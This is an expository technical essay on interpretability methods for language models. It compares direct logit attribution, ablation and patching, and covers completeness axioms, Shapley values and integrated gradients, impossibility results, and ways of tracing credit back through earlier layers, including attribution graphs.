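*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* argues that logit attribution can answer some questions. Its models must infer which operation the question mark stands for in worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14", but one example uses a different operation from the others. The study compared each head's contributions to the right and wrong operations, and measured how much less the head favored the right one when the conflicting example was present. The heads with the largest drops were mostly in late layers, and the study identifies them as the ones that fail to resolve the conflict.

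The study avoids patching because a clean activation in an early head can remove the conflict that later heads would otherwise have to resolve. A contribution instead measures what each head writes given the evidence it received.

This is a good objection to measuring total effects, but a patch can also measure direct effects. If the researcher changes only what a head sends straight to the output, no later head receives a cleaner input. With the final scale fixed, the measured effect equals the difference between the head's contributions in the two runs, which is what the study's score uses. The argument is therefore a reason to measure direct effects rather than total effects, but not a reason to prefer attribution to patching.

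Contributions can also produce false positives. Suppose an earlier component selects the wrong operation and a late head copies that decision to the output. The late head gets a high score because its preference shifts, even though it did not resolve the conflict. The study found that ablating the early heads that are sensitive to the conflicting example lowered the late heads' scores significantly more than ablating random heads did. That would happen whether the late heads were combining the evidence incorrectly or passing on an earlier mistake. The study does provide some evidence that the decision happens late. Classifiers trained on the middle layers detected both operations, while the logit lens showed strong preferences only near the end. But the logit lens shows when a decision becomes readable as a next token, and the model may have made the decision earlier in another form.

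Attribution doesn't guarantee a causal effect, so the study also ablated the heads it had found. Removing the top five late heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the conflicting prompts by 10.3 percent, relative to its accuracy with those heads intact. In the three larger models, accuracy improved by only 0.9 to 1.6 percent, with uncertainties of about the same size. Removing the early heads also often helped, so the ablations confirm that some of these heads matter but don't show which ones resolve the conflict. Attribution is therefore good evidence of which heads write toward the wrong operation, but weaker evidence of where the model chooses that operation.

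### Redundant causes

In the example with two heads that each contribute 4, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tested only single ablations would conclude that neither head matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are active and each is enough to produce the effect. In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the effect, and another, such as a backup head, would have produced it if the first had failed.

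Both make the "but-for" test fail. That test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods based on ablation therefore probably miss many relevant components, and that nobody knows how many. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns that unchanged behaviour after an intervention on a component may not rule out that the component had a role.

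Preempted causes are easier to find because a researcher can ablate the components already identified and look for new ones that start to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with GPT-2 small's backup heads. Its ranking placed a backup head above another head 94 to 97 percent of the time across the four replacement values it tried. Ranking the heads by ordinary single ablations did so 60 percent of the time with zeros and 75 percent with averages, where chance is 50 percent. With overdetermination, no component may be an obvious one to remove first, so *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* suggests searching over sets of components.

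After finding that later layers compensate for a missing one, McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an effect is the layer that has it in the intact network or the components that take over after an ablation. They suggested looking to theories of actual causation, which explain what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, as Halpern revised it in 2015. Roughly, a set of variables caused an outcome if changing their values would have prevented the outcome while some other variables, chosen by the analyst, kept their actual values. In addition, no smaller part of the set can pass the same test.

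In the earlier self-repair example, one component writes 6 and its backup writes 0, but the backup would write 6 if the first wrote nothing. Suppose the answer is "Mary" whenever the sum is above zero. Removing the first component doesn't change the answer, because the backup takes over. But if we hold the backup at its actual value of 0, removing the first component leaves a sum of 0, and the answer is no longer "Mary". The first component is therefore a cause of the answer. The backup is not a cause, because changing its output from 0 to 6 would not prevent the answer. In the example with two overdetermining heads, neither head is a cause alone, but the pair is, and each head is part of that cause.

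A component's logit contribution has a clear causal meaning because holding every other component at its actual value isolates its direct effect. If the final scale is also fixed, a component passes the causal test when it contributes at least as much as the whole logit difference. Smaller contributors may still form a cause together, or pass when the analyst holds fewer components fixed.

The researcher still has to choose whether to consider zero, an average or values from other prompts. This choice matters because the definition depends on whether some other value would have prevented the outcome, and a large enough vector from almost any component could push "Mary" below "John". The number of possible sets is also enormous, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. The result is a list of causes without percentages.

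*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes another approach, in which a cause is a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. Each of Oskin's final sets is sufficient, and removing any one member makes it insufficient, so the sets seem to fit this definition directly. But the members recompute after everything else has been removed, so their outputs may differ from those in the ordinary run. In the self-repair example, keeping only the backup would still produce "Mary", although the backup contributed nothing in the ordinary run. Comparing each member's output with and without the components outside the set would show whether the set produced the original answer or could only replace the components that did.

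## What does it prove that the shares add up?

Logit contributions always add up to the logit once the normalization scale is fixed and the total includes any constant terms. Researchers who study attribution call this property completeness, and many treat it as a basic requirement. It makes logit contributions seem more solid than ablation results, which depend on the replacement value, the token positions and the way the researcher averages. But many different lists of numbers add up to the same total, including lists in which a component appears to do the opposite of what it did.

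### One requirement, many names

An attribution method that gives each feature i a number φᵢ is complete, relative to a reference input x′, if

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The earlier example of a constant function showed why the formula needs the reference term.

The same requirement appears under other names. In game theory it is called efficiency, and it means that the players' portions of a joint payoff must add up to the whole. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass a network's output backward through the layers as "relevance". They call the requirement conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each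 neuron with its value on a reference input. They use the name summation-to-delta, because the contributions must add up to the change in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT's explanations have the same additive form as several other methods.

Bach and colleagues also warned that conservation doesn't make a decomposition unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the toy network from the earlier sections, the contributions are 1, 6, 4, 3 and −4, so the logit is 10 and the absolute total is 18. This rule gives the embedding 0.56, head A 3.33, MLP B 2.22, head C 1.67 and MLP D 2.22. These numbers add up to 10, but MLP D, which lowered the logit by 4, gets the same positive credit as MLP B, which raised it by 4. The numbers would also total 10 if each of the five components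 got 2.

Some evaluations count completeness as a sign of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods built to be complete pass such a check trivially. Logit contributions add up because a dot product distributes over a sum, so they also add up in a network with random weights.

Checking the sum does catch bookkeeping errors. If an analyst forgets the embedding or a bias, the sum differs from the logit by exactly the missing term's contribution. Nadaf's contributions for reward models left out the final normalization, so they would generally have failed this check.

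### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

The gradient of a function is the rate at which its output changes as an input changes, and it seems a natural measure of that input's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues show how it can fail with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for an output of 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

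IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets a credit of 1. The method is complete because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on cooperative games. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. With n features,

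φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when that feature joins, over all possible orders. In any one order the changes add up to the difference between having every feature and having none, so their averages do too.

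Both methods reduce to direct logit attribution when applied to the final readout function given earlier, (c₀ + … + cₙ) · u / σ, with σ fixed and a reference state in which every output is zero.

For integrated gradients, the gradient with respect to cᵢ is u/σ at every point, so its average along the path is also u/σ:

IGᵢ = (cᵢ − 0) · u / σ = cᵢ · u / σ

Adding component i to any set S changes the output by the same amount, cᵢ · u / σ. The Shapley value averages these changes using probabilities that add up to 1, so it also equals cᵢ · u / σ, which is the contribution given by direct logit attribution. DeepLIFT's rule for linear functions, which multiplies each weight by the difference from the reference, gives the same number. So does the simplest rule for passing relevance backward, as long as there is no bias and the total isn't zero.

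This agreement is a good reason to trust contributions as a measure of direct effects, but it depends on holding the scale fixed. In the earlier example, where the model divides a vector by its length and reads off the first coordinate, the components that wrote (3, 0) and (0, 4) contribute 0.6 and 0 with the scale held fixed. If the scale is recomputed for every set of components, the first component alone gives a logit of 1 and the second alone gives 0. Counting the empty set as 0, the Shapley values are then 0.8 and −0.2. Both lists add up to 0.6, but only the second reflects that the (0, 4) component lowers the logit by making the vector longer.

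Completeness alone doesn't rule out the absolute-value rule from Bach and colleagues, but linearity does. Linearity requires the attributions for a sum of functions to equal the sum of the attributions for each function. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy efficiency, linearity and two further conditions: interchangeable players get equal portions, and a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.

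*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy their axioms, citing a theorem about dividing costs. In that theorem, costs never fall as demand grows, but a network's output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get negative credit if moving features from the reference toward the input never lowers the output.

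### Equal credit, opposite ablation results

The methods can agree and still leave the effect of an ablation open. Consider two functions of two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Both f and g are 0 at the reference (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, f is 1 when both inputs are 1, and g is 1 when at least one input is 1.

The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). On this path, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α for f and 1 − x₂ = 1 − α for g, and both average 0.5. The Shapley value averages what x₁ adds over the two possible orders. In f, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In g, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Both averages are again 0.5, and x₂ gets the same values by symmetry.

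| | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output with one input removed | 0 | 1 |

Removing either input eliminates f's output but doesn't change g's. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are signals from two attention heads to a later MLP that raises the logit of "Mary". An analyst who knows only that each head gets half the credit can't tell whether the model needs both heads or whether either one is enough.

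Shrikumar and colleagues used a case like g to argue for attribution over ablation. In their example, the output stops rising once the two inputs add up to 1, so at (1, 1) removing either input changes nothing. They conclude that ablation may underestimate the importance of the inputs. That is fair if importance means a portion of the credit, but an ablation effect of zero also correctly describes what happens when one input is removed.

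Changing the reference can make the two questions have the same answer. For x₁x₂ and the reference (1, 0), *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calculates that integrated gradients give x₂ a credit of 1 and x₁ a credit of 0. For g, the same reference gives both inputs 0. In both cases, the credit for x₂ equals the effect of removing it. When the input and the reference differ in only one feature, and the method gives no credit to unchanged features, completeness requires that the changed feature get credit for the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues note that integrated gradients give no credit to unchanged features, but that some complete methods do.

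Another solution is to give credit to pairs as well as to single inputs, as an extension of Shapley values described in the taxonomy does. For f it gives each input 0 and the pair 1, and for g it gives each input 1 and the pair −1. Both lists still add up to 1, but now they differ in the same way as the ablation results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also argues for scoring groups, because it finds that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scoring pairs is manageable for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but Oskin's 46,080 neurons and attention channels form more than a billion.

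Complete methods can also disagree with each other. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues, however, added a rule to DeepLIFT because one of its other rules credits only the smaller input, which hides the fact that both inputs matter.

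### A theorem about what attributions can't show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It concerns the use of attributions to predict how a model would respond if one feature changed near its current value. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a doctor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis.

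The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. It requires two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its current one, and the reference distribution puts some weight within that range but outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, for each of the two behaviours the user wants to distinguish, some possible model behaves that way inside the neighbourhood and continues in straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU activations can behave in these ways.

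Under these assumptions, take any test that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. In the worst case over the possible models,

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves equality, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof uses the freedom to change the model far from the input. Suppose there is one feature, with a current value of 1 and a reference value of 0. Between 0.8 and 1.2, model P follows f(x) = x, which rises, and model Q follows f(x) = 2 − x, which falls. Both output 1 at the current value. Suppose both also output 0.5 at the reference, with straight lines joining the pieces. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in both models, although raising the feature near its current value raises the output of P and lowers the output of Q.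 By choosing other outputs at the reference, we could give either model any attribution we like. A positive attribution therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the output doesn't depend on the feature.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the problem might be rarer in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it extends beyond the worst case. First, they prove that for functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for the local slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time, given certain reference distributions. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. On some of the five tabular datasets, simpler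 methods that look only near the input, such as the plain gradient, did much better. On the three image datasets, those methods were also close to guessing, so the image results don't show that completeness caused the poor performance.

Complete and linear methods do recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, because its slope is the same everywhere. The plain gradient also works for any differentiable model if the change is small enough. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, if its output can't change too steeply.

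### From inputs to components

The final readout is linear when the scale is fixed, so the exception for linear models applies to it. An analyst who knows u/σ can then calculate the direct effect of any change to a component's output, not just the effect of removing it.

Total effects are different, because later layers respond non-linearly. The theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands, since direct logit attribution is not a complete attribution of the function that recomputes everything downstream. But the earlier self-repair example leads to a similar conclusion. The first component contributes 6 whether or not it has a dormant backup, but removing it lowers the total by 6 if there is no backup and by 0 if there is one. No formula that uses only the nonzero contributions from the ordinary run can predict both results.

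Shares in trained networks are less misleading than completeness would allow. In Oskin's model, a component's share correlated at 0.60 with the effect of removing it, which is far better than guessing. But that correlation is an empirical finding about particular models, and completeness gives no reason to expect it in another one.

An older experiment on image models suggests that completeness isn't what makes a score predict ablations well. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. Their measure, conductance, is the part of the inputs' credit that flows through a unit, and the conductances in any layer add up to the change in the output. At a linear readout, conductance reduces to the unit's contribution on the actual input minus its contribution on the reference input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally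 Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is equivalent to integrating gradients along a path through the hidden layer's values.

Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 images, removed each image's ten highest-scoring filters one at a time, and measured the drop in the logit of the top label. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

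| Score | Complete? | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | No | 0.92 |
| Conductance | Yes | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (average gradient along the path) | No | 0.49 |
| Activation | No | 0.07 |

The best predictor was gradient × activation, an incomplete score. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours this score because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. Their explanation is reasonable, but many researchers want to predict the effect of removing one component at a time.

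Conductance did better on a different task, choosing a few filters from which a classifier could distinguish five labels. Classifiers using five filters chosen by conductance averaged 69 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for those using five chosen by gradient × activation. Conductance was also good at finding groups of filters that matter together. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484 in the network, was enough to change the predicted label.

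### What the axioms are good for

Defenders of axioms don't have to claim that completeness predicts the results of ablations. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could show whether a bad result came from the altered input, the model or the attribution method. When deleting pixels lowers a score, the pixels may have been important, or the network may never have seen an image with missing pixels. Whether a method is complete doesn't depend on such experiments.

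Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, write that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". If a method is complete, a score of 6 means that the feature accounts for 6 units of the difference between the output and its value at the reference, and a negative score means that the feature lowered the output. Without completeness, a score of 6 may only mean that the feature ranks above one with a score of 3.

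For logit differences, these units can be converted into odds. In the earlier example, the five components contributed 0, 4, 0, 4 and −4 to the difference between "Mary" and "John". Each contribution multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by e raised to that power, so heads A and C each multiply the odds by about 55 and MLP D divides them by about 55. Starting from even odds, this gives the model's actual odds of about 55 to 1. The absolute-value rule would also give numbers that add up to 4, but converting MLP D's number into odds would make it seem that MLP D raised the odds of "Mary".

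How much it matters that the shares add up depends on how they are used. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when a model's output is used as a number, as in setting insurance premiums, rather than only to pick the top label. By that standard, the contributions to a reward model's score should add up. If the question is only which of 144 heads to study first, a ranking from an incomplete score may work just as well.

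### The same function from different parts

Implementation invariance, a popular axiom, doesn't suit components at all. It requires a method to give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it with the case of a network that has more parameters than it needs. Training might reach either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and it would be strange if an applicant's income got more credit under one set than the other. They show that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation violate the axiom, because both replace gradients with differences that don't combine correctly across layers.

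Suppose one network computes f(x) = x with a single neuron that writes x, and another computes it with two neurons that write 3x and −2x. At x = 1, with a reference of 0, the input gets a credit of 1 in both networks, as it should, because they compute the same function. The neuron in the first network has a share of 100 percent, and the neurons in the second have shares of 300 and −200 percent. These shares should differ because they describe the networks' parts, and the two networks are built differently.

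Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, deal with this by specifying the split as part of the question. They split a network into a first part h, which computes the internal values, and a second part g, which turns them into the output. A unit's influence depends only on g and the internal values, so it stays the same however h computed them. The same is true of logit contributions when the split comes just before the readout.

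A component's credit can depend on where the analyst cuts the network. In the toy network, if the cut comes just before the readout, the effect of removing head A is its direct effect, 6. If the cut comes right after head A, the effect is its total effect, 3, because g then includes MLP D's response. Completeness holds at both cuts.

Without implementation invariance, a finding about one model's components may not extend to another model that computes the same function. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same model's behaviour and that a single circuit could support several interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare models without describing their algorithms. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

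*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) goes further and argues that for explanations to generalize, they should rest on quantities that stay the same across training runs and architectures. It reports one such quantity, a single direction for subject–verb agreement that six different language models share. Requiring this kind of invariance is sensible for claims about how language models in general perform a task. A share of 300 percent in the two-neuron network still correctly describes that network, but another network that gives the same answers need not have the same share.

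## Can shares be traced back through earlier layers?

An early head can have a logit share of zero even when a later MLP turns its output into the answer. Several methods therefore divide each later component's contribution among the earlier components that fed into it, and repeat this layer by layer back to the input tokens.

Attention, normalization and activation functions are non-linear, so a component's output doesn't split neatly into one term for each of its inputs. The usual solution extends the fixed-scale approximation to the whole network. The analyst runs the model once, then freezes every head's attention weights, every normalization scale, and every neuron's gate (the ratio of its output to its input) at their values from that run. Apart from constant biases, the network is then linear for that one input, so the analyst can trace credit back through earlier layers.

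Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the target's direction is (0, 1), and there is no normalization. The embedding is (1, 0), and an early head adds (2, 0). A later MLP has one neuron, which reads the first coordinate. If that coordinate is positive, the neuron writes (0, 2) times its value. Here the coordinate is 1 + 2 = 3, so the MLP writes (0, 6) and the logit is 6.

| Component | Direct contribution | Direct share | Credit traced through the MLP | Traced share |
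|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0% | 2 | 33% |
| Early head | 0 | 0% | 4 | 67% |
| Later MLP | 6 | 100% | passed on | – |

The neuron's gate is 1, so the MLP's contribution is 2 × (1 + 2), and the head supplied 4 of the 6 logits. We can get the same result by carrying the target's direction backward through the MLP. Just before the MLP, the effective direction is (0, 1) plus the (2, 0) that the MLP adds, which is (2, 1). Its dot product with the head's output is 4.

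The head's 4 logits are part of the MLP's 6, so listing both would count those 4 twice. Traced shares add up to 100 percent only across a single cut through the network, such as everything in the residual stream just before the MLP.

In this example, removing the head lowers the logit from 6 to 2, which matches its credit of 4. Suppose instead that the neuron also has a bias of −2 and writes (0, 6) per unit. Its input is then 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the logit is still 6, and the traced credit is 6 for the embedding, 12 for the head and −12 for the bias. Removing the head turns the neuron off, so the logit falls by 6, not 12. Traced credit includes indirect effects, but it holds the gates fixed, so it misses effects that come from changing them.

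### Dividing the credit for an MLP

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, the precursor of the current methods. It splits each attention layer's contribution among the positions the layer read from, but it doesn't trace MLPs. By the middle layers, the vector at one position mixes information from several tokens, so the method also estimates how much of each vector came from each input token. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

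The mixing fractions depend on distance, so a token counts for more if the part of a layer's output that came from it is close to the whole output, as *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) explains. But a logit depends on only one direction in the vector, so "Upon" could supply half of a vector and none of the part that favours the target.

ALTI-Logit leaves the MLPs' contributions as separate terms, so in the example with the early head, it would still attribute all 6 logits to the MLP and none to the head.

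Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, trace credit through MLPs by working forward. They split the residual stream into parts, such as one part for each input token, and carry every part through the network with attention weights, normalization scales and neuron activations frozen. If aₘ is what part m adds to a neuron's input, its portion of the neuron's output is:

portion of part m = exp(aₘ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

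In the example, this gives the embedding 27 percent and the head 73 percent, close to the 33 and 67 percent from the linear calculation. But a part that lowered the neuron's input gets a portion with the same sign as one that raised it. Even a part with no effect on the neuron gets a portion, because exp(0) is 1. If the example included such a part, it would get 9 percent of the neuron's output, or 0.54 logits.

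Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method of Jantsch and colleagues, carries the target's direction backward through the layers. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each computed from the residual stream. Suppose they are 3 and 4, so the activation is 12. Tracing through the 3 while holding the 4 fixed assigns 12 units of credit, and so does tracing through the 4 while holding the 3 fixed. The method gives each path half, or 6 units, to avoid counting the output twice.

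### Dividing the credit for attention

An attention head computes a score for each position it can attend to by taking the dot product of that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. Softmax turns these attention scores into weights, which the head uses to average the value vectors. ALTI-Logit and DePass pass credit only through the values.

Relevance propagation needs extra rules for attention, because softmax and the product of attention weights and values don't fit the rules developed for image classifiers. AttnLRP supplies them, while a variant called CP-LRP passes no credit through the attention weights. Jantsch and colleagues use AttnLRP's approximation of softmax to pass a quarter of a head's credit through its query and a quarter through its keys. The other half goes through the values.

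Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, treats attention and MLP layers as lookup tables. An attention head uses its attention weights to select from values computed from the text, and an MLP uses its neurons' activations to select from vectors stored in its weights. The method freezes these selections, then divides the credit for each selected item among the components that produced the score used to select it. In attention, earlier components also produced the value, so the method sends a third of the credit through each of the query, the keys and the values.

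Nothing in the network determines whether these fractions should be thirds or quarters. When Jantsch and colleagues varied them, their method ranked input tokens best when 50 to 70 percent of the credit followed the content that layers moved. It ranked components best when about 20 percent followed that content and the rest went through gates, queries and keys. They chose 50 percent as a compromise. Chen and colleagues report that their results were stable across the settings they tried.

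### Do the scores still add up to the logit?

| Method | MLPs | Attention weights | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not traced | Fixed, no credit | Yes, if the total includes the MLPs' terms |
| DePass | Traced with exponential portions | Fixed, no credit | Yes |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Traced in two halves | Half of a head's credit | No |
| UNPACK | Traced through neurons' inputs | Two-thirds of a head's credit | Only if little cancels |

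According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the tokens' contributions and the MLPs' outputs in ALTI-Logit sum to the logit.

In Layer-wise Target Propagation, the softmax approximation includes a constant term that takes some of the credit away from the tokens. Jantsch and colleagues call this proportion small, at about 2.3 percent per layer, but over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B it adds up to about 74 percent. That matches the normalized error of 0.73 they measured between the tokens' total and the logit on 200 factual prompts. Giving every token a score of zero would produce an error of 1 on such a scale, and multiplying each token's embedding by its gradient produced an error of 1.01. The scores may still rank tokens well, but they aren't percentages of the logit.

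UNPACK loses credit when contributions cancel. To avoid dividing by a net total near zero, Chen and colleagues set a minimum size for the denominator, with rᵢ as the contributions to be divided:

size of denominator = max(|Σ rᵢ|, 0.8 × Σ |rᵢ|)

Suppose two components contribute 6 and −5 to a neuron's input. Their sum is 1, so ordinary division would give them 600 and −500 percent of the credit. The minimum denominator is 0.8 times the absolute total of 11, or 8.8, which gives them 68 and −57 percent instead. These shares add up to 11 percent, so the other 89 percent is lost at this step. The minimum applies whenever the smaller of the positive and negative sides is more than a tenth of the absolute total. Oskin's readouts had far more cancellation than this, so if inputs to heads and neurons are similar, the losses could be large.

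### Does traced credit match what the model uses?

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammar, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. To choose "has" over "have", for example, a model should rely on the noun that is the verb's subject, so a good method should rank that noun high. ALTI-Logit did this better than methods that use gradients or delete words, and its advantage over a version without the mixing fractions was clearest when the noun was far from the verb. But the test assumes that the model follows the rule a linguist would use. Ferrando and colleagues discarded two sets of sentences because a model could also get the answer from a word such as "many".

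Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching, using 200 Mary and John prompts and all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Comparison with patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Agreement on sign, same heads | 100% |
| Overlap between the two top-20 lists | 70% |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |

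The figure of 0.905 is high, but it depends on already knowing which heads have an effect. Without patching, a researcher has only the full ranking, and six of its top 20 heads are not in patching's top 20. The comparison also leaves out direct contributions, so we can't tell from it how much the tracing improved the match. However, the method is much faster than activation patching, taking 129 seconds rather than 5,371 on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

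They also removed all heads and neurons and then restored them in order of credit. On the name task, the right answer's probability rose above 140 percent of its ordinary value after they restored a tiny fraction of the components, then fell as they restored components that opposed the answer. Ranking heads by activation size scored slightly better overall on this task but worse on factual recall.

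Chen and colleagues checked whether their traces reproduced the connections that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. In GPT-2 small, certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name by changing their queries. In traces from the name movers on 100 prompts, these steering heads had a median rank of first among the inputs to the queries and appeared every time. Among the inputs to the keys, their median rank was tenth. The ranking left out the first layer's heads, which get high credit whether or not a name repeats. Tracing can therefore show which input a component acts through, which a direct share can't.

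In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influences later heads and MLPs, then subtracted the component's output from the inputs to those heads and MLPs. Within each layer, subtracting higher-scoring components tended to reduce overall prediction quality more, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 across Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores measure general influence on later layers, so the result is better evidence for the connections between components than for the credit each receives for a particular token.

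Tests that remove input tokens can be even less specific. On the test that zeroes tokens in order of credit, UNPACK passed for all 300 sentences, with a score of 0.085. Information Flow Routes, an older method, passed for 99 percent and scored 0.084, even though it gives input tokens the same credit whichever target token the analyst chooses. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding tokens that matter for almost any prediction.

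Hong and colleagues used a more practical test. They gave models questions together with false information, trained a classifier to detect untruthful activations, and used DePass to trace the classifier's signal back to the input tokens. Masking the tokens that received the most credit raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of factual prompts from 10 to 43 percent. Masking tokens chosen by an earlier method, which classifies each token's own activation, raised it to 26 percent. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the earlier method did better for two Qwen2 models on one dataset. This is good evidence that the traces find misleading words, but the experiment traced a truthfulness signal rather than a logit.

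If the aim is only to find components that can perform a task, propagation rules may not be the best choice. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by training. It beat AttnLRP on all ten tasks of a benchmark that measures how well the top-ranked heads and MLPs perform a task. On the Mary and John task in a Qwen model, it scored 1.80 and AttnLRP scored 1.30.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the freezing step to units that are easier to interpret than neurons. They trained a transcoder, a second network that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs from the residual stream. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any one token, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular sport. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the predicted outputs of that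 layer's MLP and all later ones.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. With ten million features, it predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. Because that isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalization scales, then add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

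An attribution graph shows how credit flows through this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the logits and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An error node has outputs but no inputs, so the trace stops there. The weight of an edge from one node to another is:

edge weight = source's activation × frozen connection strength

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. An edge from a feature to a logit resembles a direct contribution, but it also includes what frozen attention heads carry from that feature to the logit.

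To find the most important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edge weights and divide each by the total entering the same node. They then multiply these fractions along each path and add up the paths. If A is the matrix of fractions, the total influence of every node on every other is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

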